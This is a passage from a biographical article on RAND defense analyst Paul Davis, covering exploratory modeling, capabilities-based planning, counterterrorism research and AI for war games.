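| 50 | 2 | 20 | 1,000 km |
| 50 | 1 | 40 | 2,000 km |

An ordinary sensitivity analysis starts from a best estimate and changes one input at a time. Here it would produce the first three rows. Each change alone adds 500 kilometers, but in the last row both together add 1,500, which is 500 more than the sum of their separate effects. Exploratory analysis runs the model over all combinations of the uncertain assumptions to find choices that work acceptably across most of them. Davis (2005), in *Introduction to Multiresolution, Multiperspective Modeling (MRMPM) and Exploratory Analysis*, gave a fuller plan for the halt problem, with about 2,500 cases that varied warning time, the number of invading and allied units, the routes and spacing of the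 column, air defenses, terrain and other factors.

As with the automated war games, the number of cases grows quickly. Eight inputs with five values each make 390,625 runs, and people may not understand the results even if a computer can produce them. Davis therefore recommended small models with perhaps 3 to 12 uncertain inputs, backed by detailed models that explain where the inputs come from. Assigning probabilities makes more inputs manageable, but he warned that it can hide causes and that the uncertainties of war are often correlated. In exploratory analysis, running more cases also cannot make up for something important missing from the model, because it is missing from every case.

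A 1997 study by Davis and Manuel Carrillo explored the halt problem in desert conditions. In work for a 1996 Defense Science Board summer study, each Army missile carrying "brilliant" anti-tank submunitions had killed about three vehicles. In RAND's detailed simulations for the 1998 study, the same weapon unexpectedly killed only one-tenth to one-fifth as many.

There were good replies to each of the obvious explanations. The 1996 terrain was open and the 1998 terrain had many trees, but the targeting officer had aimed only at clearings. Only 104 of the 543 vehicles in the 1998 column were armored fighting vehicles, but the submunitions preferentially targeted armored vehicles over trucks. The 1998 column was also more spread out, but each missile covered a radius of at least four kilometers, so spacing should not have mattered much.

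Davis, Bigelow and McEver (2000), in *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation*, built a small personal-computer model to find out what had happened. It follows a group of vehicles along a road through a clearing and calculates how many are exposed when the missile arrives. Timing is critical. The armored vehicles in the 1998 simulation moved at about 76 kilometers an hour, so they would cross a one-kilometer clearing in 47 seconds. If the missile arrived two minutes late, they would be 2.5 kilometers farther on, perhaps under trees. James Bigelow compared the model with the detailed simulation's output and found another cause. An area that looked like a clearing from a distant surveillance aircraft was often a string of short open stretches when the weapon got there.

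The small model reproduced changes in effectiveness of up to a hundredfold, depending on terrain, the column's formation, the weapon and the quality of information about the target. In the simplified halt case, even a fivefold drop in the kill rate would let the column travel 2,500 kilometers. Because Davis and his colleagues built the model to explain a simulation's results, it shares any errors in how the simulation represented real missiles and forests. They treated the simulation's output like data from an experiment that might be faulty, and found several shortcomings in the simulation. Jimmie McEver wrote a simpler version of the small model that could supply corrections to theater-level models.

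### Capabilities-based planning

Davis applied the same approach to deciding which forces to buy. A typical planning case of the 1990s was a timetable in which Iraq invaded Kuwait, American forces deployed, and North Korea then invaded South Korea. It specified the enemies, the warning times and the forces on each side. Davis called this a "point scenario" because it was one point in a large space of possible wars. Adding more enemies would not solve the problem if each came with a single timetable, because a war with Iraq after ten days' warning and with several allies is very different from one with no warning and no allies.

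He developed the alternative in *New Challenges for Defense Planning* (1994), which he edited and which includes his chapter on planning for adaptiveness, and in *Adaptiveness in National Defense* (1996), written with David Gompert and Richard Kugler. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) brought this work together and described how the Pentagon could reorganize its analysis around it.

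In *Rethinking Defense Planning*, Davis (2007) defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He wanted forces that could take on new missions, cope with unexpected circumstances and withstand shocks. The three main aims were fighting wars, "environment shaping" (such as building alliances and deterring attacks), and keeping the ability to change direction later.

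Since these aims compete for money, Davis compared defense planning to managing an investment portfolio. An investor holds stocks, bonds and property because no single investment gives growth, safety and a place to live. The defense version is a table that scores each option against several aims and shows its cost. In a made-up example, two options cost the same and receive scores out of ten:

| Option | Desert invasion | Forest invasion | Peacekeeping |
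|---|---|---|---|
| More strike aircraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| More light infantry | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the three missions count equally, infantry outscores aircraft 5.3 to 4.0. If the desert invasion counts for 80 percent and the others for 10 percent each, aircraft outscore infantry 7.5 to 5.1. A single total would hide how much the choice depends on the weights. RAND lists Davis's software tools for this kind of comparison, including DynaRank (1998), a missile-defense tool (2005) and a general Portfolio Analysis Tool (2009).

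### How much the Pentagon adopted

The Pentagon adopted at least the name "capabilities-based planning". In the encyclopedia entry *Capabilities-based planning*, Davis quotes the Pentagon's 2001 announcement that planning would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary might be. In 2006 the Joint Staff had the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Davis had worked after MIT, do the groundwork for an official instruction on carrying out this kind of planning. By 2007, according to Davis, all the military departments used a long and varied list of approved scenarios. He also reported that the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and the Air Force had used RAND's portfolio approach in recent projects. This is the most direct evidence of his influence, although he was describing his own work.

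It is less clear who persuaded the Pentagon in 2001. The *Analytic Architecture* appeared a year after the decision, so it could not have prompted it. Davis's books of 1994 and 1996 came early enough, and he had access to senior officials, but at a 1996 meeting on strategic options most Pentagon leaders preferred continuity. The official wording also emphasized the enemy's capabilities, while Davis's definition emphasizes American capabilities and the need to choose among them.

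The resemblance to official strategy in the 1990s is even weaker evidence. The three parts of Defense Secretary William Cohen's strategy, "Shape, Respond, and Prepare Now", closely match Davis's three aims. But Davis claimed only that the structure was similar, and he traced the idea of environment shaping to a strategy Dick Cheney issued as Defense Secretary in 1992. Several people inside and outside government were working on the same problem after the Soviet collapse and could have reached similar answers.

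### Can planners set priorities without naming an enemy?

The most serious criticism of capabilities-based planning is that planners can use uncertainty to justify almost anything. If they name an enemy, they can count its tanks and judge how many weapons are enough, but if they don't, each armed service can imagine a future that requires its favorite program. Leaving the enemy vague can also hide a political decision about which enemy to prepare for, because a force designed to fight a large navy looks very different from one designed to fight insurgents.

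Davis replied that nobody seriously proposed spending nearly $400 billion a year as general insurance against abstract threats. Specific enemies remain in the analysis as test cases, and the fixed budget forces planners to give something up. *Threats or Capabilities?*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, favored combining the two approaches. It argued that discarding the capabilities approach would be dangerous because planners had failed to foresee the Gulf War, Kosovo, the September 11 attacks and the Iraqi insurgency.

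The reply answers the criticism that the method leaves out enemies. It only partly answers the question of priorities, because a budget forces officials to choose without showing them which choice is right. In the example of aircraft and infantry, the right choice depends on how much weight each mission gets, and no model can supply those weights. Davis's 1982 paper on the Persian Gulf had left the same question open. The portfolio method shows officials what they are giving up, and Davis accepted that they had to use their judgment for the rest.

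When the United States invaded Iraq, two years after the Pentagon announced capabilities-based planning, its forces and doctrine were unprepared for the insurgency that followed. Davis wrote that planning for the aftermath had been insufficient because important policymakers insisted the aftermath would not be a problem and the military was not interested in it. He recommended that Congress protect analysts who hold contrary views and insist that the Pentagon study the cases it would rather avoid.

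## Social science, teaching and AI, 2001 to 2026

After the September 11 attacks, Davis worked on questions that depend on what people believe and fear, such as why a community shelters insurgents and what might make a terrorist call off an attack. Much of the best knowledge about these questions was written in prose and scattered across several academic fields. Davis spent two decades trying to put it into models that analysts could run and specialists could check.

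### Deterring parts of a terrorist network

Anthony Tether, the director of DARPA, wanted a framework for deterring terrorism, so his agency asked RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses to identify what members of al-Qaeda valued and how the United States could put it at risk. Davis led RAND's six-month project. His co-author was Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist and former Green Beret who advised RAND's president.

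Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, concluded that Cold War deterrence theory was a poor model for counterterrorism. Deterrence requires that an adversary escape punishment if it holds back, but the United States meant to destroy al-Qaeda whatever the group did, and the group knew it. Al-Qaeda's leaders had also already discounted retaliation. Davis and Jenkins thought killing or imprisoning someone like Osama bin Laden was more promising than any threat.

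Davis and Jenkins argued, however, that al-Qaeda was a system of people with different things to lose. It included lieutenants, recruiters, foot soldiers, financiers, friendly governments and preachers. A rich backer might stop sending money if exposure would mean losing his comfortable life and good reputation. They therefore advised analysts to ask under what circumstances a given effort might influence a particular person to do or not do a particular thing, and thought it pointless to ask whether al-Qaeda could be deterred.

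Even a suicide bomber could be deterred from a particular attack, because people willing to die still wanted the mission to succeed. Imperfect defenses could therefore help if attackers could not predict where or when they would fail. Suppose one building stops every attacker at nine of its ten entrances but leaves the tenth unguarded, while another stops a random nine attackers in ten at every entrance. An attacker who has scouted the first building will use the unguarded entrance, but one who has scouted the second still faces a 90 percent chance of failure.

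The book widened the subject from deterrence to influence, which ranged from co-opting people and offering them inducements to crushing one group as a warning to others. Davis and Jenkins distinguished terrorists driven by the cause or the action itself from those with practical political goals. They thought governments would usually have to eradicate, deflect or isolate the first kind. Governments would also have to suppress the second, but terrorism would return unless they later dealt with the grievances behind it.

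The book drew its evidence from history and specialists' judgment, and it offered a framework without measuring how well any of its proposals worked. Two of the proposals were risky. The first was to threaten any state or group that even tolerated terrorists' acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to accept a lower standard of evidence when assigning blame. The invasion of Iraq a year later showed the danger of acting on weak evidence, because Iraq did not have the weapons that officials had cited. The second was to convince people in the Middle East that a smallpox attack on the United States would spread to their own countries. That warning was accurate, but it would not deter someone who welcomed a catastrophe.

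### Factor trees

By 2007, senior Pentagon analysts had seen several years of unsatisfying computer models of terrorism. They decided that modelers were writing programs before they understood the subject well enough, and the Defense Department asked RAND to review what social scientists knew about it. Davis and Kim Cragin edited the resulting book, *Social Science for Counterterrorism* (2009), which is about 500 pages long. Darcy Noricks wrote on the root causes of terrorism, Todd Helmus on why individuals join, and Christopher Paul on why the public supports terrorist groups.

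The research was rich but fragmented, since most scholars had studied one or two causes and few had tried to connect them. Davis connected them in a factor tree, a diagram with an outcome at the top, its main causes below, and the causes of those causes further down. A specialist could read it quickly and point out what was missing. But this simple format shows causes at only one moment, so it leaves out most feedback, such as a government crackdown that creates new grievances.

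The tree for public support, in its later form, has four main factors:

- **Effectiveness:** the organization has capable leaders, resources and a message that appeals to people.
- **Motivation:** people see something to gain or a duty to fulfill.
- **Legitimacy:** they think the violence is justified.
- **Acceptable costs:** they can tolerate the risks of helping.

To a first approximation, all four must be present. The lower-level causes can often substitute for each other, so one person may be motivated by religion and another by money.

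### Four insurgencies as a test

In RAND's *Understanding and Influencing Public Support for Insurgency and Terrorism* (2012), Davis, Eric Larson and three colleagues compared the tree with four cases: al-Qaeda, the Taliban in Afghanistan, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey, and Nepal's Maoists. They used press reports and opinion surveys for Afghanistan, and for al-Qaeda mainly statements by its leaders and other prominent figures. Doctoral students from Turkey and Nepal studied the insurgencies in their own countries.

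The team scored each lower-level factor 1 if they seldom saw it, 2 if it was present, and 3 if it was also noteworthy. A selection shows how the cases differed:

| Factor | Al-Qaeda | Taliban | PKK | Maoists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Intimidation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Appeal of ideology or religion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared grievances | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cultural acceptance of violence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
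| Social services | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Similar scores could have different causes. "Support" for the Taliban often meant that villagers cooperated with whichever side was more present and more frightening. In Turkey, the PKK had largely eliminated less violent Kurdish rivals, so for years Kurdish nationalists had few other outlets. Nepal's Maoists drew on anger at corruption and caste inequality, and they later took part in elections. Al-Qaeda lost support when it killed fellow Muslims.

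Nearly every factor in the original tree was important in at least one case, and the team found few factors that it had missed. The team did revise the tree in light of the cases, particularly by giving more weight to what the insurgent organization does, since grievances are common but only some organizations turn them into a movement.

This was a modest test. The researchers chose cases partly because data and students were available, and they revised the theory as they worked. They gave a 2 when they were uncertain, and they assumed the four main factors were necessary in every case without testing this. All four movements had lasted for years. A harder test would include groups that had similar grievances and leaders but never won much support, to see whether the tree could explain the difference.

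### Turning the tree into a calculation

RAND's *A Computational Model of Public Support for Insurgency and Terrorism* (2013) turned the diagram into a program. Each factor takes one of five values, from very low to very high, which the program represents as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Davis called this kind of model semi-quantitative because the numbers stand for rough judgments.

The model gives each necessary factor a threshold. If any of them is below its threshold, support is low; otherwise, support is the weighted average of the factors. A weighted average alone would be simpler, but it would let a very high value for one factor make up for the near absence of another. A milder version always uses the average but first reduces any necessary factor below its threshold to the minimum value of 1.

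In a made-up example, effectiveness is 7, motivation 9 and acceptability of costs 5. The factors have equal weights and a threshold of 5. Only legitimacy changes:

| Legitimacy | Plain average | Strict rule | Milder rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (low) | 6.0 | Low | 5.5 |
| 5 (medium) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A small rise in legitimacy barely changes the plain average, but under the strict rule it raises support from low to fairly high. The choice of rule also affects policy. Suppose legitimacy is 3 and the government cuts motivation from 9 to 5. The plain average falls from 6 to 5, which looks like success. Under the strict rule support does not change, because the public already rejected the violence. The government would do better to avoid anything that might make the violence seem justified.

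Nobody knows the right thresholds and weights, so the program lets an analyst vary them along with the factors and see which conclusions still hold. Davis had used this method, called exploratory analysis, to study combat in the 1990s. He also chose software that displays the program as a diagram much like the original tree, so that a political science professor could examine the model, challenge it and try changes without hiring a programmer.

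The case studies came before the program and tested only the diagram. They give some reason to believe the model includes the right factors, but they cannot show whether legitimacy has a threshold or where it is. The program is most useful for finding out whether a disagreement about such things would change a decision.

Davis reused part of the code in work with Walter Perry, John Hollywood and David Manheim on detecting potential terrorists, published in 2015 and 2016. The work addressed how to combine scraps of evidence about a person, such as travel records, an informant's report and odd behavior in an airport line. The prototype used several mathematical methods side by side to estimate the chance that the person was a threat. For one fictitious suspect, the estimate depended heavily on the method. Some methods gave too much weight to an alarmist informant, while others let many harmless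 reports hide a strong warning.

The researchers therefore wanted an analyst to look into such disagreements rather than rely on a single automatic score. They also wanted the system to clear people by finding innocent explanations for evidence that had looked incriminating. The model of why individuals turn to terrorism had not itself been validated, which would be a serious weakness in any system police used against real suspects.

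### Joining causal models to data

By the late 2010s, researchers had far more data on human behavior and better methods for finding patterns in it. Davis examined how this data-driven work should fit with causal models in two publications. He wrote the report *Priority Challenges for Social and Behavioral Research and Its Modeling* (2018) with Angela O'Mahony, a RAND colleague, and others, and edited the book *Social-Behavioral Modeling for Complex Systems* (2019) with O'Mahony and Jonathan Pfautz.

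Davis argues for joining the two approaches because they have different weaknesses. Data-driven researchers tend to use what they can measure, such as the size of an army, and their models describe correlations. Researchers who start from a causal theory can include an army's fighting spirit, which may matter more but is difficult to measure. Theory can also help with situations that have never occurred. But a theory may be wrong, and data can expose the error.

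He proposed a way to use both in one calculation. Suppose a researcher has data on public support, *Q*, and on its four main factors, *X*₁ to *X*₄. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit a sum of the factors. Davis would add the causal model's own prediction, *T*, as another term:

*Q* = *a* + *b* × *T* + *c*₁*X*₁ + *c*₂*X*₂ + *c*₃*X*₃ + *c*₄*X*₄

The fit will show whether the theory is good. If it is, *b* will be large and the *c* terms will be small corrections. Adding *T* also makes it possible to represent a rule that all four factors are necessary. The ordinary regression cannot do this, because in it more of one factor can always compensate for less of another.

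The method is sensible but hard to apply to terrorism because it needs many cases with measurements of things like perceived legitimacy, and such data are scarce. Because *T* is calculated from the same four factors, it may also be impossible to separate its effect from theirs in a small sample. Davis had tested the idea successfully, but only on the output of detailed simulations, where data are plentiful and the causes are known.

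A model that fits the early spread of a disease without representing what causes that spread will overestimate later infections if frightened people begin to stay at home. RAND lists a 2021 paper by Davis on including such changes in behavior in models of COVID-19.

### Simpler models of an adversary

The decision models in the RSAS worked technically but were too complex for the government to take over or maintain easily. Davis kept some of their ideas and built much smaller models of particular leaders, including Saddam Hussein around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and later North Korea's Kim Jong Il. Each model lists a leader's options, how the leader might judge them, and what could distort that judgment, such as desperation. Davis wanted at least two versions of each because nobody knows how an adversary reasons.

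In the 2010s he developed this work with the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses. A model of how North Korea decides has to include North Korea's view of the United States, which in turn includes a view of North Korea. The researchers made each model simpler than the one before to avoid an endless series of models.

They then designed a war game in South Korea to test the approach with human players. Most of what the players came up with was already in the model, but they thought of additional options and reasoned somewhat differently, so the researchers revised the model. Davis thought the two methods should be combined this way, using games to find what a model lacks and the model to examine far more cases than people have time to play. But the players were guessing how North Korea's leaders would think, so agreement between the game and the model is weak evidence about North Korea.

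### Artificial intelligence for war games

In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022), written with Paul Bracken of Yale University, Davis returned to the subject he had worked on in the 1980s. The paper considers conflicts with countries that have weapons of mass destruction and can also fight in space, in cyberspace and with precise long-range missiles.

Above all, they recommended that AI help people in war games, and software agents in simulations, understand how an adversary might see a crisis, since the adversary may be uncertain or mistaken. Suppose Blue scatters its bombers among many airfields to protect them. Red might see this as a precaution, a bluff or preparation for an attack. An AI aid that offered only the most likely interpretation, a precaution, would leave Blue unprepared for a Red leader who expected an attack and decided to strike first. A better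 aid would work out what Red might do under each interpretation. The concern goes back to the RSAS, in which Ivan could act on a false picture of Sam.

Davis and Bracken also warned that AI would give distorted advice on deterrence unless it allowed for both escalation to a catastrophe with no winner and conflicts with meaningful winners and losers. A program that treated every nuclear war as mutual suicide could not explain why a leader might risk a limited strike, while one that searched only for ways to win might recommend escalation because it underestimated the chance of losing control.

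Davis and Bracken discussed designing families of models, simulations and war games in which AI would perform several functions. They also discussed decision aids, some of which would not use AI. They wanted theory, history, simulation and earlier games to inform these aids. A one-page table of how Red might interpret each of Blue's moves could be enough for a team with ten minutes to decide.

Nuclear-armed powers have never fought a war in which they used nuclear weapons on each other, so a modern AI program, like the Red Agent, has no real cases to draw on. Simulated wars provide more examples, but a program that learns from them absorbs the assumptions of whoever built the simulation. The old objection that an automated adversary reflects its authors' opinions therefore still applies, and modern AI may make those opinions harder to find.

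The journal published the article online in 2022 and printed it in 2025, in an issue that opened with Wong, Ryseff and Riggs (2025), *Artificial intelligence and wargaming*. By then developers were putting large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, into military simulations. *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, describes a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to make war games more efficient by adding language models to AFSIM, a widely used program for simulating weapons and missions.

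Language models can respond to moves that no rule writer foresaw. Such moves were a constant difficulty for the agents of the 1980s. But language models are harder to check than the readable rules of the RSAS, because a model's explanation of its move may not match the process that produced it. Faster games would let analysts examine more cases but would not make the simulated adversary more realistic.

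### What analysts owe the people they advise

Analysts have long had a duty not to misstate their results. In *A New Ethical Principle for Analysts Who Use Models*, Davis (2021) argued that they now also have an obligation to give decision makers the information they need to hedge as well as is feasible. He thought so because the stakes are often high and modern methods can deal with deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the right model or on how likely different outcomes are.

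In the simplified halt problem, an analyst would meet the older standard of honesty by reporting only the best estimate, that the armored column would stop after 500 kilometers. Under Davis's principle, the analyst should also report that the column could travel 2,000 kilometers if there were fewer aircraft than expected and they were less effective, and say which affordable preparations would limit the damage.

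An official may not welcome the extra information, especially if it weakens the case for a program they favor. A briefing that covers every uncertainty can also be as useless as one that covers none, so applying the principle requires judging which uncertainties could change the decision. Davis addressed the officials' side of the problem in a paper with Steven Popper on what policymakers should demand.

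Davis returned to multiresolution, multiperspective modeling in *Broad and Selectively Deep* (2023), an article in the journal *Information*. As the title suggests, the approach combines a broad view of a problem with detail in selected places.

### Teaching, panels and honors

After the RSAS years, Davis spent 1991 to 1996 as one of RAND's corporate research managers and later became a senior principal researcher. By 2002 he was also a professor at RAND's graduate school, which later became the Pardee RAND Graduate School and, in 2025, the RAND School of Public Policy. He taught policy analysis, and courses at the school used factor trees. In 2021 he published a paper on reforming how universities teach policy studies to better prepare students for complex systems.

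He served on the Naval Studies Board of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, and on studies for the Defense Science Board. His work for the National Academies included a 1997 study of deterrence after the Cold War, the 2005 study of the Navy's analytical capabilities, and a 2008 study of conventional prompt global strike, which means non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets at short notice. He also took part in international research groups.

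According to the biographical note in Davis and Jenkins, Davis received a distinguished civilian service medal for his government work on the Persian Gulf and on what became U.S. Central Command, the successor to the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force. He has since retired from RAND's regular staff but remains an adjunct researcher.
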